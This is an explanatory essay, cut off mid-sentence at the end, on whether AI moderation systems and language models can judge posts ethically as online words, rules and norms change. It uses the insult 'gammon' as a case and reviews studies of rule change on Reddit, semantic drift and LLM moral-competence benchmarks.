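# Can AI systems make ethical judgements as online norms change?

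## Norms, rules and moral principles online

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online community keeps, hides or removes. People once did nearly all of it, but AI systems now do a large part. A moderation classifier takes a post and returns a label or a score, such as the probability that the post is hateful. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer people's questions, including moral ones, and have to keep their own answers within bounds. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes this as moderation of content that the system itself produces. Other AI agents hold accounts in online communities and post much as members do. Each of these systems needs a standard to judge by, but communities keep changing both their words and their standards.

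"Gammon" is a British word for a cut of cured pork that has also become a political insult. In 2017 a children's author posted a picture of nine audience members from *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme, and called them "the Great Wall of Gammon". The word caught on as an insult for older white men with right-wing or reactionary views, particularly Brexit supporters, whose faces supposedly turn pink when they argue about politics. In *Hatevolution*, a study of how language models handle changing hate speech, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) note that the word gained a new meaning, moved into political talk and took on a negative tone at the same time.

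### Social norms

A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. This is roughly the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out. On her account, a person who follows a norm believes that enough of the relevant people conform in a given kind of situation (an empirical expectation). She also believes that enough of them expect her to conform, and may punish her if she does not (a normative expectation). Her wish to conform depends on these beliefs, and without them she may well stop. How many people count as "enough" differs from person to person, and a norm can survive a fair amount of deviance.

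*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) uses a two-player game to show how expectations affect behaviour. Each player can cooperate or defect. Without a norm, each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both defect. If a norm of cooperation exists and both players have the right expectations, mutual cooperation becomes the best outcome and mutual defection the second best. Defecting against a cooperator drops to third because of the sanctions that follow. Each player now does best by matching the other's choice, so there are two stable outcomes, one in which both players follow the norm and one in which neither does.

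Plausibly, a clever insult in a forum wins attention while everyone else stays polite, and a shared expectation of politeness removes that advantage. A norm can therefore collapse simply because members stop expecting decency from each other, even if none of them has changed her mind about what is decent.

Newcomers and machines both find it hard to infer a group's expectations from its posts. Behaviour alone does not distinguish a norm from a habit. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, for example, and would do so whatever their neighbours did. Private opinions can also be a poor guide to expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A system that inferred the landlords' expectations from their own opinions would have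 been wrong. Not everyone would call such a case a norm. Brennan and colleagues, whose rival account the encyclopedia also reports, require that a significant share of the group hold the attitude in question and that a significant share know this. Bicchieri's version seems more useful for predicting how a forum will react to a post, since people act on what they think others expect.

A convention is looser than a social norm. Bicchieri's examples are greetings and languages, where everyone gains by doing what the others do and a lone deviant mostly harms herself. The meaning of "gammon" is a convention in this sense, while social norms govern whether one may call a man a gammon. The word's meaning and the norms about using it can change separately, which is why we distinguish language drift from standard drift.

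### Written rules, moral principles and metanorms

A written rule is a standard that a platform or community has put into words, such as a hate speech policy or the list of rules at the top of a forum. It closely matches Bicchieri's description of legal norms, except that a company or volunteer moderator takes the place of the state. Somebody issued the rule on a known date, and the text specifies who must follow it, under what conditions and with what penalty. Social norms are usually unspoken and much less specific, and they have no known start date. A platform can also rewrite its policy in an afternoon, but nobody can change a norm so directly.

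Some authors use "norm" for both written and unwritten standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, for instance, takes norms to be a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. Leibo and colleagues also use this wide sense, but they distinguish explicit norms from implicit ones. Explicit norms are those that people can state as rules, including laws. Implicit norms are those that people cannot put into one agreed wording, although they agree about the instances, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Leibo and colleagues observe that a human moderator draws on both kinds, applying the forum's rules with common sense and a memory of how the community dealt with earlier trouble. If that is right, an AI system that has only the rules is missing part of the standard.

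A moral principle differs from a norm or a rule in that people feel bound by it regardless of what others do. Bicchieri's test is whether "others did it" works as an excuse. Someone who has not paid her dues can reasonably reply that nobody pays, but a soldier who has killed prisoners cannot defend himself by saying that his fellow soldiers did the same. Moral norms also tend to have universal content, such as the norm against harming people without reason. Bicchieri grants that the sharpness of the line is debatable. In the case of "gammon", one member of a forum may hold "do not mock people for their complexion" as a moral principle, while another follows it only as a convention of the forum.

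Metanorms are norms about how to react when someone breaks a norm. The political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced them to explain why people punish offenders even though punishing takes effort and benefits everybody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that metanorms raise the same problem again, since somebody must enforce them too. The notion is still useful for describing what people expect, and moderation consists largely of reactions to broken norms, such as ignoring a post, answering it, reporting it or banning its author.

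In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang, Bicchieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models predict how people react to norm violations. They asked 871 people what observers would do and should do about 450 everyday violations from a collection built on Reddit posts. The answers depended heavily on closeness, with raters choosing "do nothing" in 22% of cases for family and close friends, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. Raters also expected gossip more than they approved of it, a difference that a single question about right and wrong would miss.

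Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, too often predicted sanctions where people expected inaction, and they agreed less with the raters as social distance grew. The commercial models did shift towards inaction for strangers, but not far enough. Most members of a large forum are presumably strangers to each other, so the models' predictions may be less reliable there. However, some scenarios had as few as three raters, the scenarios concern matters like wearing a brother's underwear, and none of this shows directly how a model would treat a reported post.

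### Describing, applying and judging

A moderator who calls a post unacceptable may mean that the community disapproves of such posts, that the post breaks a rule, or that it is wrong to write such things. These are different claims, and an AI system can judge one well and another poorly.

Describing a community's standard is an empirical task. Ofcom, the British media regulator, commissioned such a description from the research company Ipsos MORI. According to Ipsos' *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio*, 368 people rated the acceptability of 186 words for broadcasting over five days in February 2021, and discussion groups then discussed the words in more depth. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021) puts "gammon" in the mildest category, with a medium level of recognition. People who knew the insult found it less offensive than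 other derogatory words because it targets people's attitudes rather than their identity.

Even a careful description has limits. The respondents gave their views about television and radio, and views about a forum may differ. In Bicchieri's terms, the responses were also personal beliefs, not expectations about others. Descriptions also go out of date. Ipsos had done similar research in 2016, and Ofcom has updated its *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2021) to report a new survey of 4,289 adults in March 2026. A description is not a rule, either. LBC's *Gammon, remoaner, Karen and snowflake added to Ofcom's list of offensive words* (2021) reported that Ofcom insisted the words on its list were not banned, although it would take them into account when judging programmes.

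Applying a standard means deciding what it implies for a particular case. Participants in Ofcom's 2021 research usually had clear views about how offensive a word was, but they often struggled to rate its use without knowing the context. They wanted to know who was speaking to whom, what the speaker had said, how, and why. Two judges can therefore hold the same standard and still disagree about a post because they interpret the post differently.

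Whether the standard is right is a moral question that no survey can answer. Bicchieri discusses honour killing, the murder of a woman by relatives who believe that she has stained the family's name. The expectations behind it are real and the community punishes families that refuse, so on her account it is a social norm. Describing that norm accurately and applying it without error would not make it any less horrific. She also notes that people have an ingrained tendency to conclude that the way things are must be right. Training a system to match a community's verdicts would build that inference into it, and a high rate of agreement with those verdicts is not evidence that they are good.

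### Where a system keeps its standard

A language model's behaviour depends first on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and so picks up how people in many communities use words and what they praise or scold. This stage does not mark any one community's standard as the one to follow. Trainers then adjust the model using feedback from people who compare or rate its answers, or from another model that does so guided by written principles. This second stage favours the standard of the raters or of whoever wrote the principles. A moderation classifier often gets its standard more directly, from posts that annotators have labelled as hateful or harmless.

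A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. Di Bonaventura and colleagues list September 2021 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and October 2023 for its GPT-4o. They give no date for four of the twelve entries in their overview, including two commercial moderation tools, Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API, for which a date would be most useful. The cutoff shows only how recent the training data could be. That data usually contains more text from before a change than from after it, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that classifiers therefore rely on older associations. Their example is "gammon" in its older sense of ham, though they report no separate test of that word.

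An operator can also put a standard in the prompt, the text the model receives when it is used. In this approach, called policy-as-prompt, the prompt includes both the written rule and the post, and the operator can change the rule the same day. Editing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still interprets the rule using the vocabulary it learned in training. An instruction to remove political insults does little about "gammon" if the model has only seen the word used for ham.

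Finally, a search step can add text to the prompt, such as the forum's current rules, past decisions by its moderators, or last month's posts containing the word. This can supply examples of how people have used the word since the model's training cutoff. However, someone has to choose where the system searches, and that choice partly determines whose standard it finds.

### One comment in two forums

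The comment "Look at that gammon, pink all over" could appear under a photograph of a roast in a cooking forum, or under a picture of a man in a television audience in a politics forum. It could be posted in 2015, before "gammon" spread as an insult, or in 2019, after it had.

| Forum and year | Likely meaning | What the case demands |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, 2015 | Ham | Applying a standard that nobody disputes |
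| Politics, 2015 | A jibe at the man's complexion | Describing whether this forum tolerates remarks about looks, then applying that |
| Cooking, 2019 | Ham | Applying the standard, with attention to the setting |
| Politics, 2019 | A political insult | Describing, applying, and possibly judging the standard itself |

On the 2015 politics forum, "gammon" could already have been rude, because British journalists had compared faces to gammon for years, though without any political point. A model trained only on text from before 2017 might therefore recognise that the 2019 comment is rude but miss its political meaning, or it might read the comment as a remark about food. If an operator learns of the insult and bans the word, the system will also remove harmless recipes from the 2019 cooking forum.

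Anyone judging the word in the politics forum of 2019 has to know what it means and whether the regulars treat it as banter or abuse. Ofcom's national rating is weak evidence of how the regulars treat it. Suppose the forum also has a written rule against attacks on people for their race or age. Critics of the word say it attacks people for both, while its defenders say it targets an attitude that people choose. The rule's wording does not settle the dispute, so anyone applying the rule has to take a side. Even when a comment clearly breaks the rule, the metanorm remains an open question, because members may expect a moderator to let a mild insult pass.

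Under a moral principle against ridiculing people for their skin, calling someone a "gammon" would be wrong even in a forum where everyone laughs at it. Whether a classifier applies that principle depends on the standard its operators chose. An agent that posts in the forum must also decide whether to apply it to its own comments. If the agent uses the insult because other members do, that excuse is acceptable under Bicchieri's test for social norms but not for moral ones.

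## What changes online, and how fast

The faster a community's standard changes, the sooner an AI system's standard goes out of date. "Gammon" is a single word, picked because it changed, so it may make change look quicker than it usually is. A forum's vocabulary, written rules and accepted behaviour can all change. These need separate measurements, since a forum may pick up a new insult within a month while its rule against insults stays the same for years.

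### Platform rules

Karg's *Would it stay up?* tracks the hate speech rules of nine platforms, including X, TikTok, Snapchat and LinkedIn, from 2022 to 2026. Truth Social has no hate speech rule, so Karg uses its full guidelines instead. The texts come from the Platform Governance Archive, a public collection of company policies. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, presents the archive in its announcement *From disinformation to hate speech* (2023) as a way to follow 15 years of rule changes. Karg counts a new version only if it changes what the rule prohibits or allows, not if it only changes the wording or page layout, which leaves 29 versions.

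The 29 versions probably include the text each platform started with, because one is a Snapchat rule from 2022, the first year covered, though Karg doesn't say so outright. Subtracting nine opening versions leaves 20 changes over roughly four and a half years, or about 0.5 changes per platform a year (one every two years). If the 29 excludes the opening versions, the rate rises to about 0.7. On either count, a platform's hate speech rule typically lasts more than a year before its substance changes.

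Karg also tests whether the changes would alter a machine's verdicts. Zentropi's CoPE model reads each version of a rule with the same test statement and decides whether the rule applies, so a different verdict should come from the change in the rule. However, CoPE is less reliable when a rule is brief and general. Snapchat, for example, forbids demeaning, defaming or encouraging discrimination against people on grounds that include immigration status. CoPE applied this rule to a statement criticising immigration policy, which Karg had written as an example of what should stay up. CoPE's confidence in its mistaken verdicts was as high as 79%. Karg tests only the written rules and makes no claim about what the platforms actually remove.

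Policy changes come in clusters, which a yearly average hides. After Elon Musk took over Twitter, now X, in October 2022, HIIG found the most pronounced changes in the rules on misinformation, although many people had also feared weaker rules on hate speech. Meta rewrote its rules in January 2025 along with a wider change of direction. An operator who relied on the yearly average would have been unprepared both times.

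### The rules of individual forums

On Reddit, volunteer moderators write rules for their own forums, called subreddits, in addition to the company's sitewide policy. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, collected 67,545 distinct rules from 5,225 subreddits, which together hold about two thirds of Reddit's content. They used subreddit pages archived by the Wayback Machine between April 2018 and December 2023. The average period without a change to a subreddit's rules lasted 378 days.

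That average could be off in either direction. Some subreddits have only one archived copy every six months, so the archive may miss a rule that moderators added and soon withdrew, making the periods look longer than they were. Other periods look shorter than they were because they began before the study or continued after it. More importantly for moderation, a change to any rule ends a period. The median subreddit has seven rules, and a new requirement for post titles counts as much as a new ban on slurs, so a subreddit's hate speech rule probably lasts a good deal longer than 378 days.

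*The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) goes further back, to 2011, using 10,183 archived copies from 2,281 subreddits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the rules into 12 categories, such as harassment, hate speech and spam, and matched the majority of three human coders on 67% of a sample. The coders agreed with each other only slightly more, so the categories themselves seem to be blurry.

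The researchers then grouped subreddits that tended to have the same kinds of rules into seven "regimes". Minimalist subreddits have few rules. Basic Civility subreddits usually ban harassment and little else, while Content Curation subreddits regulate topic and format. Safety & Non-Commercial subreddits ban both harassment and advertising. Broad Regulation subreddits cover the most subjects and are the most likely to have a hate speech rule, though only 48% of them do. Strict Regulation subreddits focus on format, spam and the moderators' powers. The seventh regime contains subreddits with jokes or unusual local rules.

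Van Koevering and colleagues compared the sequence of regimes that each subreddit went through and found six types of trajectory, each with one clearly dominant regime. The largest type, with 634 subreddits, stays mostly in Basic Civility. Subreddits of two types switched regime about twice on average, and the rest about once. The data must miss some switches, because there are only four or five archived copies per subreddit on average. Even so, most forums seem to keep the same general approach for years and edit the details.

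When subreddits switch, they tend to add rules, with 1,160 moves to heavier regulation and 796 to lighter. New subreddits also start with more rules than they used to. Between 2011 and 2013, 37–51% of each year's new subreddits began as Minimalist, but that share later fell steeply. Van Koevering and colleagues call this trend irreversible, which seems too strong when about two in five moves were to lighter regulation. They also counted 2,691 rewrites that changed at least half of a subreddit's mix of rule categories, and only 52% of these increased the number of rules.

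The researchers expected older communities to adopt new rules more slowly, but the evidence for this is mixed. Each additional month of age lowers the log-odds that a subreddit will adopt a hate speech rule that another subreddit already has by 0.007. If that effect stays constant, it cuts the odds by about a third over five years. The same five years would raise the odds of moving into the Basic Civility regime by about a quarter and nearly double the odds of moving into Strict Regulation, though the last estimate is less certain. Size is a more consistent predictor than age, as larger subreddits were more likely to adopt every kind of rule and every regime.

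Some kinds of rule also change more than others. Van Koevering and colleagues divided the number of changes in each category by the number of rules they observed in it, which gave 1.08 for rules about enforcement, 0.82 for hate speech and 0.70 for harassment. These are not monthly rates, because the gaps between archived copies are irregular. Claude may also have sometimes put a reworded rule in a different category, which would count as a change even if the substance was the same. I therefore trust the ranking more than the numbers.

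Rule changes on Reddit also cluster in time, with increases around the site's redesign in May 2018, its new hate speech policy in June 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. After June 2020, subreddits became less likely to copy hate speech rules from one another. Van Koevering and colleagues suggest that moderators saw less need for a local rule once Reddit enforced its own. If so, an AI system that reads only a subreddit's own rules will miss part of the standard that applies there.

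### Words

Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, measured how quickly words change meaning on three online platforms. The main data cover 171 months, or about 14 years, of the relationships board on PTT, Taiwan's largest anonymous bulletin board. The other data come from eight subreddits on Reddit and from the first eight weeks of MoltBook, a network whose members are all AI agents.

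The method represents a word's meaning as a position in a mathematical space, calculated from the words that appear around it. Words used in similar ways are close together. Drift is the average distance that thousands of words move from one portion of text to the next. A second measure compares each word's 25 nearest neighbours before and after, and equals 1 if all of them stay the same.

| Community | Time between portions | Average drift | Overlap of neighbours |
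|---|---|---|---|
| PTT | One month | 0.111 | 0.332 |
| Reddit | One week | 0.120 | 0.384 |
| MoltBook | One week | 0.226 | 0.268 |

Reddit's words drifted about as far in a week as PTT's did in a month, but this doesn't show that Reddit changes four times as fast, because a month of text averages out more random variation than a week does. Random variation also affects the comparison between MoltBook and PTT. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the time order, measured drift was still 0.101 on MoltBook and 0.017 on PTT. Subtracting these values from the original measurements is a crude correction, but it reduces MoltBook's drift from twice PTT's to about 1.3 times.

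Lin and colleagues also tested whether words that moved a lot in one period tended to do so in the next. On PTT and Reddit they did, and the pattern depended on the order of the periods. On MoltBook, shuffling the weeks made no significant difference. The researchers think this is because people remember how others used a word last month, whereas the agents' weights are fixed, so nothing posted on MoltBook changes the underlying models. That is plausible, but eight weeks is very little data. They tried to rule out MoltBook's newness as the cause by looking at a new subreddit, r/vibecoding, which did show a significant pattern in its first eight weeks. But its score was lower than MoltBook's (0.082 against 0.167), so the case rests on the significance tests and not on the size of the effect.

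A word's meaning can also change while the word stays popular. Lin and colleagues followed 17 words in groups of three to six, enough to illustrate such changes but too few for a statistical test. One was a PTT insult that they translate as "disgusting-man". It stayed in frequent use, but over about a decade its neighbouring words changed from ones like "weirdo" and "lecher" to ones like "pervert" and "chauvinist". On MoltBook, more than 521 agents in over 80 sub-communities began using "crustafarian", a name for followers of a religion that agents had invented. Its neighbouring words then shifted from that group's vocabulary towards general religious terms. A moderation tool that only counts how often a word appears would miss both changes.

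Averages over thousands of words can hide changes in the few that matter most to a moderator. Most of a forum's vocabulary could stay the same while one harmless noun becomes an insult, as "gammon" did. The study reports no rate for such changes, but one new word, "crustafarian", spread across a network within weeks.

### What members accept

Acceptance is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on what members expect of each other. Neither Reddit study measured it, but Leibmann and colleagues examined 3.8 million posts and comments in which members discussed how their subreddits were run. In an average subreddit, 11% of these were positive, 57% neutral and 32% negative, and these proportions barely changed over more than five years. After moderators added a rule, the negative share fell by 0.77 percentage points, but the effect wore off after about six months.

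These figures describe opinions about moderators, which could stay the same while norms change. Members could be just as annoyed with moderators in 2023 as in 2018 but laugh at quite different jokes. Rule changes aren't a reliable measure of changing norms either, since moderators may write down a norm that members have followed for years or ban something that members still accept.

Experiments give some idea of how norms could shift. In a 2018 study, Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 to 30 people play an online game in which pairs tried to give the same name to a pictured face. After each group settled on a name, the researchers introduced people instructed to push a different one. When these people made up about a quarter of the group, they could usually win over everyone else, while smaller minorities generally failed.

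The result concerns a convention in Bicchieri's sense, and nobody has a moral stake in the outcome. People probably give up a name for a face more easily than a belief about which insults are cruel, so the threshold for a moral norm may be higher than a quarter. We also can't infer from a threshold how long a real forum takes to reach it. But the result does suggest that slow change in the past is weak evidence about the next month, because a dissenting minority can grow for years with little visible effect and then change the group's behaviour quickly.

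### How often a system would need updating

Vocabulary probably changes fastest, at least for the small set of words that moderators care about. Written rules are next, changing substantively every year or two. Accepted behaviour probably changes slowest most of the time, but this is a guess from thin evidence, and behaviour may also change abruptly. The claim that online standards change fast is therefore much better supported for words than for rules or norms.

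These rates give a rough estimate of how soon a stored copy of a written rule goes out of date, assuming changes arrive at random at a constant rate. At 0.5 changes a year, a copy of a platform's hate speech rule has about a 4% chance of being out of date after a month and a 39% chance after a year. For a subreddit's full set of rules, which lasts 378 days on average, the chances are about 8% and 62%. Keeping the risk below 5% would mean checking the platform's rule every 37 days and the subreddit's rules every 19. Real changes bunch together, so the risk is higher around a change of owner or a political crisis. Checking a web page takes almost no effort, though, so an operator might as well do it daily and replace the stored text only when it has changed.

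No similar calculation is possible for words. A new insult can spread within weeks, so it seems reasonable to check recent posts weekly for words that members have begun to report or argue about. Most other words don't need checking this often. A model that learns new usage only when its developer retrains it, say once a year, will learn some important insults too late, even if it handles nearly all of the forum's vocabulary correctly.

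Ofcom has surveyed attitudes to offensive language about every five years, which is the nearest thing to an established interval for checking what behaviour people accept. That is too long for a forum whose membership can turn over much faster. A sensible minimum would be to ask members once a year what they expect of each other, and again when many newcomers arrive or when members start to dispute removals they used to accept.

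## What counts as ethical reasoning, and how well models do it

A system with an up-to-date standard can still misjudge a post by overlooking an important fact or giving it too little weight. It may also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Suppose a classifier removes "Look at that gammon, pink all over" from the politics forum of 2019. It may have detected a taunt about a man's appearance, or it may only have learned that moderators usually remove comments containing "gammon". Both methods usually give the same verdict, but their verdicts diverge once members start using the word differently.

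### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs. Moral competence is the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations, such as who gets hurt or what somebody promised. The paper gives mostly practical reasons for caring about competence. A system that responds to the right considerations should keep answering well in new cases, so evidence of competence helps people predict its behaviour and decide how far to trust it.

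Competence is hard to test, partly because models imitate well. UAB Reporter (2026), the magazine of co-author Joshua May's university, explains that language models have absorbed the standard moral test questions along with experts' commentary on them. A good answer may therefore come from recall. Haas and colleagues want new questions that no model has seen, designed so that a model can't succeed by guessing what the questioner hopes to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a case few people are likely to have discussed online. They also want testers to repeat each question in different formats, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

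Another difficulty is that a moral verdict depends on many considerations, which differ from case to case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A test of competence has to vary both relevant and irrelevant facts and check that the verdict changes only in response to the relevant ones.

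Clever test design can't remove the problem of moral pluralism. Standards differ between cultures and between areas of life, so the tester has to decide whose answer counts as appropriate before scoring anything. Haas and colleagues suggest that addressing this may take a global effort to write separate tests for different cultures. Online forums have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a joke that is appropriate in one may be cruel in another.

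May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, although he thinks future ones might be. But if adequate tests don't exist yet, that is more a reason to withhold judgement than to deny competence.

### Predicting other people's verdicts

AI systems do best on tests of prediction. *AI models exceed individual human accuracy in predicting everyday social norms* (Strimling and colleagues, 2025) used 555 everyday situations that people had rated for social appropriateness, and compared how far each model and each participant was from the average rating. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than every participant, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro later came closer than nearly all of them. This is impressive for a system that has to describe a community's standard, at least where the community resembles the people who gave the ratings.

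Models did worse on longer, messier stories, although the models tested were older. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, on 10,826 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a subreddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Members reply with one of five verdicts, which blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The comment with the most net upvotes supplies the official verdict. The models judged the posts using the subreddit's own definitions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts from October 2022 to March 2023 to avoid any in the models' training data.

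The models differed widely from Reddit and from each other. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by MINT Lab at the Australian National University, gives some of the figures. Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the poster and blamed the other party in 86.9%. Agreement between models ranged from −0.64 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet most of these models were not answering at random. When asked again, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku agreed with their earlier verdicts at 0.85 and 0.89, so each had a stable tendency. The seven models' pooled verdicts came close to Reddit's consensus, though no single model's did.

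Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, let models answer in their own words. Their 3,023 dilemmas come from a Danish radio programme in which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners on matters such as noisy neighbours and former partners. One language model extracted every action that the panel or the tested model had recommended or advised against, and another matched the suggestions that meant the same thing. The score is the average of two measures:

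- stated agreement, the number of matched suggestions on which both sides take the same stance, divided by the total number of suggestions from both sides;
- explicit agreement, the share of matched suggestions on which both sides take the same stance.

Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small open-weight model, came first with 0.568. GPT-5 scored 0.521, Gemini 3 Flash 0.516 and Odin Large, from a Danish company, came last with 0.484. Under the formula used, two identical lists would score only 0.5 on stated agreement if each suggestion matched exactly one other, so the highest possible average would be 0.75. The formula also gives longer answers lower scores for the same number of agreements. If the panel and a model each make eight suggestions, four agreements give 0.25, but if the model makes sixteen, they give only 0.17. Mistral Small wrote shorter answers than its larger relative, so its lead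 may come as much from brevity as from a better grasp of Danish norms. Kostiuk and colleagues also did not check whether their final scores correspond to people's own sense of how far two pieces of advice agree.

In Rai and colleagues' study of metanorms, models of the GPT-5.2 generation were worse at predicting what people thought observers *should* do than what they *would* do. A moderation system usually needs to predict what people think *should* be done. The paper gives two different sets of averages, so only the direction of this result is reliable.

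Rai and colleagues also show that models with similar overall scores can make different kinds of errors. Precision is the share of predicted reactions that people also expected, and recall is the share of expected reactions that the model predicted. F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1. For strangers' reactions, Claude had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73, while a Llama model had 0.69 and 0.96. Their F1 scores are similar, at about 0.76 and 0.80. But a forum that relied on the Llama model would expect outrage too often, while one that relied on Claude would miss about a quarter of it.

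### Why a correct prediction may involve no reasoning

An average is an odd standard for judging individuals, because it may be a view that none of them holds. Suppose four members rate a "gammon" joke from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (fine), and two answer 1 and two answer 5. The average is 3, so a model that answers 3 is exactly right, while every member is off by two points. The model scores better than all of them without resolving their disagreement about whether the joke is harmless. Strimling and colleagues' result is compatible with excellent moral reasoning, but a system that only reproduced the average opinion would do just as well.

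Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger, so nobody would call it good at mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because most people accept that arithmetic has correct answers independent of opinion, while many doubt that morality does. It works better for moral principles than for social norms, since a forum's norms depend partly on its members' opinions.

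In one post from Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data, two models reached the same verdict as Reddit's top comment for a different reason. A woman had refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, because she thought her sister should learn to ask for it herself. The top comment blamed the woman because her sister's whole future was at stake, which made it the wrong time to teach confidence. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed her for a lack of empathy with an anxious person. The paper prints explanations from seven models, some shortened by the researchers, and none mentions the risk of pregnancy. A test that compared only verdicts would give GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 full marks here, but they might well have given the same answer if the sister had wanted a coffee, a case the Reddit commenter treats differently.

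Most tests would not detect this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models in *Beyond Verdicts*. All but one of the papers scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only 33 asked the models for justifications, and three checked whether a model could identify when it needed more information.

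Tests that grade the reasoning have started to appear, including *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026). According to MINT Lab, it has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts, and models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. The models had apparently learned to give inoffensive advice better than they had learned to argue for it. But a written argument doesn't prove how a model reached its verdict, because the model can write a good justification for a conclusion it reached in some other way.

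### Picking out the facts that matter

Researchers usually write moral test cases in which every sentence is morally relevant, such as "Tom promised to help his sick neighbour but went to a party." Kilov and colleagues, most of whom belong to MINT Lab, argue that this spares the model the hardest part of the task, which is noticing which features of a situation carry moral weight. They call this skill moral sensitivity. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper in their survey that gave models a raw stream of information to search for such features.

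Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments in which they asked six models from 2024 and early 2025, as well as lay people, to read short stories. For each story, participants and models had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgement and identify what other information would be useful. Other people, 590 in one experiment and 586 in the other, then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks. The first experiment used 12 stories from published collections, which may have been in the models' training data. The second used 12 new stories based on unpublished accounts. These avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details.

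The researchers report results as log-odds, which convert into the chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the lay person's. The table gives these chances for listing relevant features, where 50% would be a tie.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
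| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the published stories, no model did clearly worse than the lay people on any of the five points, and GPT-4o did better on four. On the new stories, three models did worse than the lay people at finding the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting them. No model clearly differed from the lay people in giving reasons or drawing conclusions on the new stories. This fits the idea that the models had trouble noticing what matters but then reasoned about as well as people.

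The reversal is modest in these terms, though Kilov and colleagues call it striking. Raters still preferred Claude's list of features about four times in ten. They also often disagreed with each other, with 72–73% choosing the majority option on a typical comparison. Random choices would still have put that figure a little over 60%, because votes in a small panel rarely split evenly.

The researchers collected several human answers for each story and used the best one, so the models were compared with better answers than lay people typically give. That makes the models' success on the published stories more impressive and their failure on the new ones less damning. The two experiments also differed in more than the buried facts. The raters came mostly from North America in the first and from Britain in the second, and GPT-4o rewrote the new stories, which may have helped it do about as well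 as people on them.

Another problem is that the raters were members of the public, so this test of competence also relies on popular judgements, though here they are judgements of reasoning. Professional moral philosophers also answered the new stories and did no better than lay people on any point. Either philosophical training adds little to everyday moral skill, or the raters couldn't recognise what it adds. If they missed it in the philosophers' answers, they may have missed it in the models' answers too.

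Even with these doubts, the experiment resembles moderation more than most experiments do. A reported comment comes with a thread, a picture, a history between the people involved and a lot of chatter, and nobody has removed the irrelevant parts. Giving a classifier only the comment removes them, but it also removes the relevant context.

### What newer models ignore and what sways them

Results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may understate the abilities of current systems. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a researcher who has long worked on the subject stresses how much AI moral reasoning has improved over the last seven or eight years. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested the later models Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Several of the paper's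 researchers, including Haas, work at Google DeepMind, which makes the two Gemini models.

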